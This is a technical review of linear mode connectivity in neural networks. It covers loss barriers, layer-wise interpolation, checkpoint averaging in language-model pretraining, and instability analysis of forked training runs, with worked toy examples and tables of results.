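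The height of a barrier depends on the line's direction as well as its length. When Kiss and colleagues moved each network in a random direction, accuracy barely changed, even over a distance equal to that between the network and its aligned partner. Along lines five times as long, accuracy stayed nearly constant for a short stretch and then fell sharply.

Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared how the loss changes in different directions around two small networks trained on MNIST. They perturbed the final networks toward the average of the two, in random directions within the space spanned by all the checkpoints saved at every epoch, and in random directions perpendicular to that space. The loss rose most toward the average and least within the checkpoints' space. A flatness measurement based on random directions can therefore miss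 the barrier between two networks.

### Interpolating one layer at a time

Adilova and colleagues also asked which layers produce the barrier. They averaged a single layer of two networks, took every other layer from just one of them, and compared the resulting loss with the mean loss of the original networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, no single layer produced a barrier, although averaging the whole networks did. This held when the networks had different initial weights, saw the data in a different order, or trained on separate parts of the data.

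Averaging progressively more layers from either end of the network showed that the middle layers were responsible for the barrier. Many of the shallowest or deepest layers could be averaged together without one. Tests with randomly chosen layers and with sliding groups of adjacent layers supported this, and VGG-11 behaved similarly. The learning rate also mattered. With a low rate and different initial weights, averaging the shallow layers produced a barrier too.

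Some language models were clear exceptions. In a small GPT-style model whose first and last layers shared weights, averaging only the last layer produced a barrier as large as averaging the whole network. The barrier was smaller when the two layers had separate weights. Smaller models in the Pythia family, which have separate weights for these layers, also had substantial last-layer barriers, unlike the larger model tested. In vision transformers, the most sensitive weights were in the early attention and fully connected layers.

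The loss can also depend on which network supplies the layers that are not averaged. In the two-weight network, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss. Averaging only the second weight gives a loss of 2.25 if the first weight comes from the first solution, and 0.14 if it comes from the second. Adilova and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry in vision transformers, where the loss rose more slowly when the flatter network supplied the other layers.

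A deep linear network, which has no nonlinear operations between its layers, offers a partial explanation for the missing single-layer barriers. If only one layer changes, the output changes linearly with α, so the squared error is convex along the line. Adilova and colleagues proved this for any depth. But one end of that line is a hybrid, with one layer from the second network and the rest from the first. Convexity keeps the loss below the chord to this hybrid, which guarantees low loss along the line only if the hybrid has low loss.

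In federated learning, separate clients train on their own data and combine their weights. Adilova and colleagues tried averaging only the sensitive layers, or only the others, in this setting. The partial averages performed about equally well, so knowing which layers were sensitive didn't improve averaging in practice.

### Why single-layer barriers do not add up

When several layers change together, the effect of each change on the loss depends on the changes in the other layers. At the solution (1, 1) of the two-weight network, raising either weight by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01. Raising both by 0.1 gives 0.0441, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.0001, because the changes nearly cancel.

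The second-order formula expresses this interaction through the Hessian's cross-layer blocks. If the Hessians at the two endpoints are similar, the estimate at the midpoint is

B(½) ≈ ⅛ Σ_ℓ Σ_m d_ℓᵀH_ℓm d_m,

where d_ℓ is the difference in layer ℓ and H_ℓm contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights of layers ℓ and m. Single-layer interpolation measures only the terms with ℓ = m. A network with 20 layers has 20 of these and 380 cross-layer terms, which may add to the barrier or reduce it. Small single-layer barriers are therefore compatible with a large barrier for the whole network.

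Singh and colleagues applied a single-layer version of their formula to ResNet-18 and described the match with measured barriers as "rather faithful". They inserted the interpolated layer into each network, averaged the resulting losses, and found that a close prediction required both distance and curvature. The single-layer formula also avoids the main mathematical objection to the full one, because the network at the far end of the line is a hybrid, with one layer taken from the other network, and need not be at a minimum. The quadratic term can therefore be larger than the terms the formula neglects.

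*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) uses the same combination of distance and curvature to decide how strongly to merge each layer. Merging a layer with moderate curvature can do more harm than merging one with very high curvature, if the first layer's weights differ a lot between the models and the second's hardly differ. To save computation, the method replaces the curvature along d with an average over all directions. Adilova and colleagues found much higher curvature toward another trained network than in random directions, which suggests that this average will often underestimate the harm.

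## Comparing checkpoints from one training run

The earliest interpolation experiments compared a run's random initial weights with its trained weights. Later work on language models compares checkpoints that are much closer together, and the loss is often lower in the middle of the line than at either end. A barrier score can't show this dip, but the dip makes it possible to average checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate.

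### From initial to final weights

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from initial to final parameters for seven models, including convolutional networks and a recurrent language model. A coarse grid could have missed small obstacles, so for one MNIST network they evaluated the loss at 200 values of α across the whole line and another 200 within each of its first and last hundredths. They found no obstacles. In principle, someone who knew the right direction could have trained that network with a rough search along one line.

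For two of the models, the loss rose along part of the line. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a wide but low barrier near its initial weights, and the line for a generative model called an MP-DBM passed through a second minimum with high loss. SGD had avoided this obstacle during training by going around the minimum.

Lucas and colleagues later showed that the steady fall in loss depends on the training settings. They trained small classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and counted how often the loss rose anywhere along the line. Rises were more common with Adam, with large learning rates and with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch.

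| Optimizer | Batch normalization | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| SGD | No | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Adam | Yes | 17% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Adam | No | 0% | 0% | None trained well | None trained well |

Some of these percentages cover only four networks. The initial weights also affect whether the loss rises along a line. Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batch normalization, the loss rose somewhere along 54% of the lines, but along none when each block of layers was initialized to pass its input through unchanged.

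Lucas and colleagues explain the steady fall in loss by looking at how the network's outputs change. As α increases, the output for one example traces a curve from its initial value to its final value. If that curve turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the output can only get closer to its final value. To move away, it would have to head in a direction more than 90 degrees from the final value and then turn back. They proved this for squared error on a single example. For whole datasets, they found that loss tended to rise more when the curves turned more, and that the curves turned more when the weights had moved farther.

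They also drew lines to the same trained weights from random starting points that training had never used, and the loss behaved the same way. The result was similar for two copies of the language model RoBERTa trained on Esperanto text, where the loss fell steadily from each starting point to both solutions. We can therefore infer little about the route that training took from how the loss changes along the line.

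### The long plateau

In larger networks, the loss and error often stay near their initial values for most of the line. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to depth, small initial weights and the last layer's biases (constants added to each class's score).

If the initial weights are close to zero, every layer at position α has roughly α times its final weights. In a network with r layers, the part of the score that depends on the input is a product of all the layers, so it scales as α^r. The last-layer biases scale only as α, so they dominate until α is large. For example, suppose that at the end of training the input-dependent part favors the correct class by 10 points and the biases favor another class by 1. The interpolated network predicts the correct class only when 10α^r exceeds α. This requires α above about 0.32 with 3 layers and about 0.86 with 16.

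When Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by training networks without biases, the error plateau became much shorter or disappeared. Scaling the biases as α^r during interpolation also shortened it. They proved for a simplified model that biases can become unequal even when every class has the same number of examples, because the class the network learns last ends up with the largest bias. This mechanism can produce a plateau even when the training problem is easy.

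Vlaar and Frankle varied the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to test whether the shape of the loss along the line tracks the trained network's test accuracy.

- With weight decay of 0.0001, the loss always fell steadily. At 0.0005 it had a plateau and accuracy was highest. With still more weight decay the plateau remained, but accuracy dropped.
- With a fixed learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001, the loss fell steadily. At 0.01 it did not, yet this network was more accurate than the other two.
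- Pretraining on ImageNet produced a steady fall and better accuracy, while training on fewer examples produced a steady fall and worse accuracy.

The learning-rate result is also evidence against distance as a general explanation for rises in loss, since the network trained with the highest rate should have moved furthest. In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle trained networks starting from the top of a barrier. The loss there was higher than at random initialization, but the resulting networks were more accurate than those trained from scratch. These findings give little reason to use the initial-to-final line to judge how difficult or successful training was.

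### Lines within language-model pretraining

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. One common schedule raises the learning rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run (the stable phase) and then lowers it quickly (the decay phase). The loss falls slowly in the stable phase and sharply in the decay phase.

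In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 25 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. On the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss dipped in the middle. They then trained a copy of the 20-billion-token checkpoint for the same 5 billion tokens with a decaying learning rate. On the line from that checkpoint to the end of the decaying run, the loss fell smoothly.

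In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same dip over much shorter intervals. They trained GPT-2 Small, which also has 124 million weights, for 20,000 steps on the web dataset FineWeb and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. Late in training, the loss along the line between consecutive checkpoints was U-shaped, with a midpoint well below both ends. When they replaced each checkpoint with the average of the latest eight, the loss fell steadily along the line from each average to the next.

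### A worked valley

A simple valley reproduces the dip in loss between two checkpoints. Let the loss be ½hx², where x is the signed distance from the valley floor and h = 100 is the curvature. Checkpoints at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 both have a loss of 0.5, but their midpoint is on the valley floor at x = 0, where the loss is 0.

Neither checkpoint is at a minimum, so the second-order formula without gradients gets the sign wrong again and predicts a barrier of 0.5.

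To include progress during training, we can add a second direction, y, along which the valley floor drops by 0.05 per unit. In this example, the run crosses the valley from (x, y) = (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 1) in the stable phase, and settles from (0.1, 0) to (0.01, 1) in the decay phase.

| α | Stable phase: loss | Decay phase: loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.126 |
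| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.450 | −0.045 |

Losses are relative to the floor at y = 0. Both runs make the same progress along the floor, but the stable run appears to improve by only 0.05, while the decaying run improves by 0.545. The chord-baseline barrier is zero in both columns, so it can't distinguish them. To record the difference, one can also report how far the lowest point on the line lies below the better endpoint, which is 0.475 in the stable phase and zero in the decay phase.

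Checkpoints on exactly opposite sides of the valley are a special case. A real network has many steep directions, and two checkpoints far enough apart in training are likely to have unrelated displacements across the valley. The extra loss from being up the valley walls is then, on average, half as large at the midpoint as at the checkpoints. Averaging the weights of N such checkpoints reduces this extra loss to 1/N of its original value, so averaging eight would remove seven-eighths of it.

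### Where the valley is an assumption

Wen and colleagues call this picture a river valley. The river is a curve along the valley floor where the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. All other directions are steep. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream, but noise keeps pushing them up the valley walls. Lowering the rate lets them settle near the river, which reveals progress that the noise had hidden.

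The loss due to height on the walls is roughly proportional to the learning rate. With curvature h and gradient noise g of variance σ², each step is x ← (1−ηh)x + ηg, and the variance of x settles at ησ²/(2h−ηh²). Multiplying by ½h gives an expected loss of about ησ²/4 when ηh is small. Averaging should therefore help less in this model as the learning rate falls, which is what Zhou and colleagues observed. Plain averages had a lower loss than individual checkpoints while the learning rate was high, but this advantage faded as the rate decayed.

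The proofs depend on strong simplifications. Wen and colleagues assume a one-dimensional river, and for training with noise they also assume that the river is straight and that the noise acts only across the valley. Zhou and colleagues add the assumption that the valley walls have constant curvature. Nobody derived these conditions from a real language model. The dip alone also doesn't establish that there is a river, because two noisy checkpoints on opposite sides of an ordinary round bowl would produce the same dip. The steady fall in loss between averaged checkpoints is more informative, since it shows that training is still making progress after averaging has canceled most of the noise.

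Wen and colleagues suggest why language data might create such a valley. They built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and showed that the loss is flatter for cities where nearly everyone has the same name. Predictable text would then correspond to the river and ambiguous text to the walls. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language, learning-rate decay helped more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388). This result supports their explanation in a language designed to show the effect, but doesn't establish that ordinary text produces the same geometry.

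### Does one direction dominate?

Zhou and colleagues also measured how the averaged checkpoints spread out in weight space. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion weights, more than 94% of the variance among five consecutive averages lay in one direction. The unaveraged checkpoints spread over several directions.

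They take the 94% figure as evidence of steady movement along a river, and argue that averaging a random walk would not produce it. But consecutive averages of eight checkpoints have seven checkpoints in common, so averaging turns even a random walk into a smooth curve. For a walk with independent steps in a very high-dimensional space, five consecutive points have about 65% of their variance in one direction, while five consecutive averages of eight points have about 96%. A walk with no preferred direction would therefore also produce a percentage this high.

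The loss is better evidence. Nothing about a random walk would make the loss fall from one average to the next, but it did fall. Zhou and colleagues then moved beyond the latest average in the dominant direction, stopping when the validation loss got worse, and reached a lower loss without more training. They call this method Extra-Merge.

Moving forward along the river may help partly by recovering progress that training had already made, since an average of eight checkpoints saved 500 steps apart is centered 1,750 steps before the newest one. On the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, Extra-Merge raised the average score on four benchmarks from 56.88 to 57.47, compared with 57.07 for the plain average. Extra-Merge used this average benchmark score to choose how far to move, so the small gain is probably somewhat overstated.

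### Averaging instead of decaying

If learning-rate decay mainly brings the weights down to the valley floor, averaging checkpoints from the stable phase should achieve something similar. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) connect the two by working out how much each update contributes to the average. Each checkpoint equals the first one plus all the updates since then, so an early update appears in more of the checkpoints than a late one. An equal average of five consecutive checkpoints scales the four updates between them by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which resembles a linear decay of the learning rate.

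More generally, if checkpoint j has weight c_j in the average, then update i has strength

w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + … + c_k,

where k is the last checkpoint. To imitate a chosen decay schedule, one sets c_j = w_j − w_{j+1} for the checkpoints between the first and last. The last gets c_k = w_k, and the first gets whatever weight remains.

This arithmetic is exact for updates that have already happened, but a run with a decaying learning rate would have visited different weights and computed different gradients there. In the valley with h = 100, for example, a learning rate of 0.015 without noise multiplies x by −0.5 at each step, so a run starting at 0.1 visits −0.05 and then 0.025. Averaging these three points equally gives 0.025, with strengths of ⅔ and ⅓ for the two updates. Training with those strengths would use learning rates of 0.01 and 0.005, so the first step would reach the valley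 floor at x = 0 and the second would stay there.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, choose the checkpoint weights to remove this mismatch for quadratic losses. In the example, the weights become 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, and the average is exactly zero. They also prove that no method can remove the mismatch for every smooth loss, because two different losses can produce identical checkpoints, gradients and loss values under ordinary training but lead to different endpoints when the steps shrink. Saved checkpoints therefore determine the result of a decay only approximately, with an unavoidable error proportional to the cube of the step size.

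Tian and colleagues compared checkpoint averaging with actual learning-rate decay at a much larger scale. They started from a language model with 16.3 billion weights, 1.4 billion of them used for each token, that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. In one branch, they decayed the learning rate over another 400 billion tokens. In the other, they kept it constant and averaged the checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the decayed model, although its language-modeling loss was slightly higher (0.697 against 0.675). Each score is from the branch's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, so selection may account for some of the difference.

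The valley model can explain the averaged model's higher loss, since an average keeps some of the noise and lags behind the newest checkpoint, but not its better benchmark scores. Tian and colleagues suggest that the averaged model generalizes better.

Most of the benefit came from the first few checkpoints. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, a single checkpoint scored 60.33, and averages of two, four and eight scored 62.77, 63.36 and 63.78. Averaging sixteen did no better than averaging eight. These diminishing returns are consistent with the 1/N rule, though benchmark scores can't test it directly because they aren't losses. Tian and colleagues got no further improvement from averaging checkpoints from the decay phase or from decaying the learning rate after averaging, which fits the idea that averaging and decay remove the same noise.

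Averaging checkpoints over longer windows is riskier. Wang, Kong and colleagues compared their averaging weights with those of *WSM* on public checkpoints of two models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenEuroLLM-Prelude-9B. Their method scored lower in 21 of 36 comparisons over the shortest windows, of roughly 0.4 trillion tokens, but higher in 29 of 36 over the longest, of about 1.5 trillion. The largest differences, of 33 to 36 points, were on math problems for Prelude, partly because the *WSM* averages often failed to generate answers properly.

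Such a failure would be unexpected in a straight valley. If the loss were convex across the whole window, an averaged checkpoint's loss could not exceed the weighted mean of the losses of the checkpoints in the average. The researchers measured benchmark scores rather than loss, so the result doesn't prove that the window contains a barrier, but it does show that a dip in loss between neighboring checkpoints can't justify averaging over an arbitrarily long stretch of training. They also had no matching runs with real learning-rate decay, so the comparison can't show which method imitates decay better.

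### Stages of training without measurements

Most direct evidence about straight lines between checkpoints in language-model pretraining comes from small models late in training. Wen and colleagues show one pair of checkpoints for each phase, with both pairs starting at 20 billion tokens. Zhou and colleagues' main results cover only the second half of training, where they say averaging becomes effective. Tian and colleagues start earlier. They compare averaged models with real decay at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens and find that the scores stay close, but they don't report losses along the lines between checkpoints. None of these measurements covers the warmup or the first part of the stable phase.

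Experiments on image classifiers give some reason to expect different behavior early in training. Frankle interpolated from many intermediate checkpoints to the final weights of the same run and recorded the largest rise in test loss along each line.

| Network and dataset | Total steps | Rises begin at about step | Rises disappear after step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 |
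| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 |

Frankle found almost no barrier on the straight line from the initial weights to the final weights, but did find one when the line started at a slightly later checkpoint. For ResNet-50, checkpoints continued to show a barrier until about 44% of the way through training. A small MNIST network had no barrier from any checkpoint. Frankle's lines all end at the final weights, so they are much longer than the 500-step lines in *Extra-Merge*, and the loss could still dip between two neighboring checkpoints from early training.

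## Forking a run to find when its outcome is settled

Measuring how much of a run's outcome was due to chance requires repeating part of the training, because checkpoints from a single run can't show this. Frankle and colleagues do this by training sibling runs from the same checkpoint. If there is no barrier between the siblings at the end of training, they conclude that noise after the fork point does not affect which linearly connected region the run reaches.

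### Instability analysis

For a run of T steps, the method works as follows:

1. Train a network from random weights to step k, the fork point.
2. Make two copies of its weights.
3. Train both copies to step T with the same settings but different SGD noise.
4. Measure the barrier on the line between the two final networks. This is the instability at step k.
5. Repeat with other values of k to find the fork point from which instability is near zero.

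Instability analysis is one kind of forked-run experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the general design, in which researchers continue training several times from the same checkpoint and vary one factor, such as SGD noise, data order or the random seed.

The double well L(θ) = (θ²−1)² shows why the fork point matters. Gradient descent moves a point just right of 0 to the minimum at θ = 1, and one just left of 0 to the minimum at θ = −1. Suppose two copies fork at θ = 0.01 and noise then pushes one of them by −0.02. That copy ends at −1 and the other at 1, with a barrier of height 1 between them. If they fork at θ = 0.5 instead, both copies end at 1 despite the same push, and there is no barrier.

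In this example the barrier between two siblings is either 0 or 1, so the average over many pairs is the share of pairs with a barrier of 1. A gradual fall in average instability could therefore mean that fewer pairs have a barrier between them, or that the barriers are lower.

### When image classifiers become stable

Frankle and colleagues applied the method to five image classifiers. They first forked each run at step 0, so the siblings shared only their initial weights. LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, was already stable, and its error rose by less than a percentage point along the line. Error for the four larger networks rose to the level of random guessing.

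Moving the fork later reduced the barrier on test data in every case, and all four networks became stable well before the end of training.

| Network and dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | About 33% | 22% |
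| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | About 55% | 24% |

On training data, ResNet-50 became stable later than this and Inception-v3 never did, so the table's dates for the ImageNet networks are best read as the earliest plausible ones. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports the same general pattern in a deeper network, a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100. The average loss along the line between siblings falls as they share more epochs of training.

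The networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. ResNet-50 was misclassifying more than half of its test images. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones, although the two ImageNet networks were already closer to their final weights.

Siblings also ended up far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between stable siblings was more than half the distance that a network travels during all of training. For Inception-v3 it was about half, and for ResNet-50 about a quarter. This distance shrank steadily as the fork moved later, with no visible change where the barrier disappeared.

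The number of images that two siblings classified differently did not show a transition either. Frankle and colleagues counted these images for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In unpruned networks, the count was about the same at almost every fork point, whether or not there was a barrier. So after the early transition, the linearly connected region a run will reach is fixed, but its final weights and many of its predictions can still vary.

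### Is it just shorter training?

A later fork leaves the copies less time to separate, which could reduce the barrier by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for a full T steps after every fork, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The instability was indistinguishable from that in the original experiment for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

Shorter training was already an unlikely explanation for these two networks. Forking at step 2,000 removes only about 3% of ResNet-20's training, which could hardly explain a change from total collapse to no barrier. Forking removes 20% of ResNet-50's training, which is a more serious concern, but the control covers only the CIFAR-10 networks.

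### Barriers form long before training ends

Instability analysis measures the barrier at the end of training, so it doesn't show when the siblings separated. To find out, Frankle and colleagues also interpolated between siblings of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 after every epoch. With a fork at step 0, the barrier grew quickly, along with the networks' accuracy. The barrier between two networks that are close to random guessing can only be very small, and it can get larger as they improve. With a fork at step 2,000, there was generally no barrier at any epoch, so the siblings stayed linearly connected throughout training rather than separating and reconnecting later.

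In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh and colleagues forked a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 of a 160-epoch run on CIFAR-10 and tracked the whole error curve between siblings during training.

- Siblings that forked at epoch 0 had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout training.
- Siblings that forked after a few epochs first descended together. Within 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge had formed between them, and it lasted until the end.
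- Siblings that forked much later had only a small bump between them.

These curves help explain the gradual fall in average instability. In the double well, a later fork makes a split less likely but doesn't change the barrier's height. In ResNet-20, the barrier was lower after a later fork, so fewer splits are not the only reason the average falls.

Singh and colleagues compare training to walking down a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who separate near the top may end up on opposite sides of a high ridge, while walkers who separate further down can have only a lower ridge between them. Two other measurements fit this picture. When the fork came earlier, the angle between the siblings' final weights was larger. The direction from one sibling to the other also settled sooner, as one would expect if a high ridge had separated them almost at once. But both measurements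 come from the same network, and other pictures of the loss surface might also explain them.

If ridges usually form this early, one could detect an unstable fork after 20 epochs instead of 160. Singh and colleagues leave open whether an early measurement can also predict the final height of the barrier.

### What else changes at the same time

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Deep learning versus kernel learning*, 2020) ran the fork experiment alongside several other measurements of the same networks, mainly ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that the first two to three epochs determine the linearly connected region in which training ends. This is somewhat earlier than Frankle and colleagues' estimate for ResNet-20, which was step 2,000, or about five epochs. Both estimates depend on the choice of fork points and on how small a barrier counts as zero.

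The most informative of the other measurements concerns the neural tangent kernel,

κ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ,

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs for input x with respect to its weights. The kernel describes how a small training step on x′ changes the outputs for x. If it stayed constant, training the network would be equivalent to training a model that is linear in its weights. Large changes in the kernel are therefore a sign that the network is learning new features of the data.

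Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs and then at a slower, constant rate. They also replaced the network partway through training with its linear approximation and trained that instead. The approximation matched the full network's performance when they switched after 15% to 45% of training. Switching earlier gave worse results, even though the final region had long been settled by then. The network was evidently still learning useful features inside that region.

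The two changes happen at about the same time, which suggests a connection but does not show that one causes the other. Many properties of a network change quickly at the start of training, so several would coincide with the drop in instability even if they were unrelated to it.

### Which pruned networks train to full accuracy

Frankle and colleagues also used instability analysis on a puzzle about pruning, which means removing weights from a network. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could have trained to full accuracy on its own. The evidence for it comes from iterative magnitude pruning:

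1. Train the full network to completion.
2. Remove the weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step k, and train the subnetwork from there.
4. Repeat until only the desired share of weights is left.

In small experiments, this procedure with k = 0 had found subnetworks that reached full accuracy, but it failed for standard networks on harder tasks. Frankle and colleagues tested whether these successes and failures corresponded to stability. They forked each subnetwork at step k, trained two copies with different noise and measured the barrier between them. For the two ImageNet networks, they pruned all at once to save computation.

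| Network | Accuracy lost by the subnetwork when k = 0 | Subnetwork stable from | Full network stable from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | Step 500 | Step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | Epoch 5 | Epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | Epoch 6 | Epoch 28 |

All four subnetworks were unstable at k = 0. When Frankle and colleagues reset the weights to later steps, the subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy at almost the same reset step. In versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a low learning rate or a long warmup, the subnetworks were stable from step 0 and came within 0.2 points of full accuracy from there.

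Stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for full accuracy in general. The unpruned ResNet-20 is unstable at step 0 but still reaches full accuracy. Randomly pruned versions of LeNet showed only a slight rise in error between siblings, yet did not reach full accuracy. Stability and full accuracy do coincide in subnetworks that have lost most of their weights through magnitude pruning. ResNet-20 subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy together when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained, and VGG-16 subnetworks did so when between 6.9% and 1.5% remained. With less than 13.4% of the weights in ResNet-20, or less than 1.2% in VGG-16, the subnetworks never reached full accuracy, although their error still fell when they became stable.

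Two other results suggest that unstable subnetworks have trouble with optimization itself. Unstable subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 never reached zero training error, while stable ones did. Siblings also disagreed more when ResNet-20 subnetworks were unstable. Two siblings forked at step 0 classified about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images differently, compared with about 350 once the subnetworks were stable. Part of that drop reflects higher accuracy, since more accurate networks agree more often. But disagreement also fell from 50% to 21% of the maximum possible at the networks' error rates.

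### One perturbation instead of continuing noise

SGD noise is awkward to use for measuring sensitivity because it continues after the fork, so the final barrier mixes the effect of noise at step k with the effects of noise at every later step. The size of the noise also depends on the training settings. Kwok and colleagues avoid both problems with their spawn-and-perturb method. They train a network to step t, copy it, add one small random change to the weights of one copy, and train both to the end with identical data order and augmentation. They also make the hardware's calculations deterministic. Without the perturbation, the two copies finish exactly equal, so any difference between them must come from the perturbation.

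The experiments use two kinds of perturbation, with sizes measured relative to the size of the network's initial weights. A batch perturbation points along the gradient for one random batch, which imitates an extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation is random noise shaped like the initial weights, so it includes directions that training would rarely take.

In ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of this size to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights. Changing a single weight still produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the differences that ordinary hardware introduces between runs. Fixing every random seed therefore does not guarantee linearly connected networks if the hardware can round calculations differently from run to run.

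This sensitivity dropped very quickly. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. The learning rate was still rising at that point, in a warmup that lasted for the first 2% of training, so a falling learning rate can't explain the drop. By halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% produced any barrier. Frankle and colleagues could not have seen this later gain in stability, because their measure is already near zero from step 2,000 on.

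The direction of the perturbation made little difference at the start of training, when Gaussian and batch perturbations both produced high barriers. Later, the networks withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. Results from SGD noise may therefore not apply to other kinds of perturbation.

### Do the copies learn different functions?

The copies in these experiments start with their neurons in the same order, but training might lead them to the same solution with some neurons swapped. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering one copy's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but this did not lower the barriers.

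Their matching algorithm only approximates the best order of the neurons, so a better one might have reduced the barriers. Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same algorithm does reduce barriers between networks with different initial weights. They also compared the outputs of the networks' last hidden block, using a similarity measure that does not depend on neuron order. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar outputs, and averaging the predictions of less similar pairs gave higher accuracy. Both results support the view that the copies had learned different functions.

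### Why the growth is not exponential

The sensitivity to tiny changes resembles chaos in physical systems, where small differences grow exponentially. There is a simple reason to expect the same here. If d is a small difference between the weights of two copies and H is the Hessian, then one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns d into approximately

(I − ηH)d.

The difference grows at every step if the curvature along d is negative or greater than 2/η. In the double well, the curvature near 0 is −4. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, each step multiplies a small difference by 1.2, and 20 steps multiply it by about 38.

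Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance and the barrier between copies of ResNet-20 throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were also nearly identical, whereas under the linear approximation, a perturbation ten times as large would have produced a distance ten times as large.

These measurements rule out steady exponential growth, but not a short burst of it at the beginning. In the double well, the gap between two copies on opposite sides of 0 grows exponentially at first, then levels off at 2, the distance between the minima, however small the original push was. The same pattern in training would also explain why the size of the perturbation hardly mattered.

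### Effects of training settings

Warmup has the most consistent effect. When Kwok and colleagues lengthened the warmup from 2% to 20% of training, the network withstood larger perturbations. A wider and shallower network, ResNet-8, was even more stable. Combining the two changes improved stability more than either alone, but perturbations at initialization still produced barriers.

Altıntaş and colleagues studied much simpler networks on MNIST, forking them at initialization and using ordinary SGD noise. They started with networks that have no nonlinear operations. With one layer, such a network is a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so there should be no barrier. Adding layers makes the loss non-convex, because the weights of different layers multiply each other, even though the network still can't compute anything new. The table gives the barriers in percentage points of test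 error, for batches of 1,024 images.

| Layers | SGD, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

SGD kept even the eight-layer network connected, while Adam produced barriers that grew sharply with depth. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam also made ResNet-20 less stable. For a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, Altıntaş and colleagues measured a barrier of 2.86 points with Adam at the higher learning rate. A warmup over the first 5% of training reduced it to 0.23. The large effect of this brief change is further evidence that the outcome is settled early.

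Once networks are nonlinear, deeper ones have higher barriers under SGD as well. Altıntaş and colleagues also compared types of hidden layer. The network remained connected when each neuron received only a patch of the image, but barriers appeared when all patches shared the same weights, as they do in a convolutional network. Weight sharing may therefore be one reason standard image classifiers are unstable at initialization.

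The evidence on batch size and weight decay is contradictory. Kwok and colleagues say in their main text that larger batches made ResNet-20 more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but in an appendix they say the opposite about both. Their runs with larger batches also had 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, so batch size was not the only difference. In the small networks of Altıntaş and colleagues, neither setting had a significant effect. There is no good basis yet for using either setting to control barriers.

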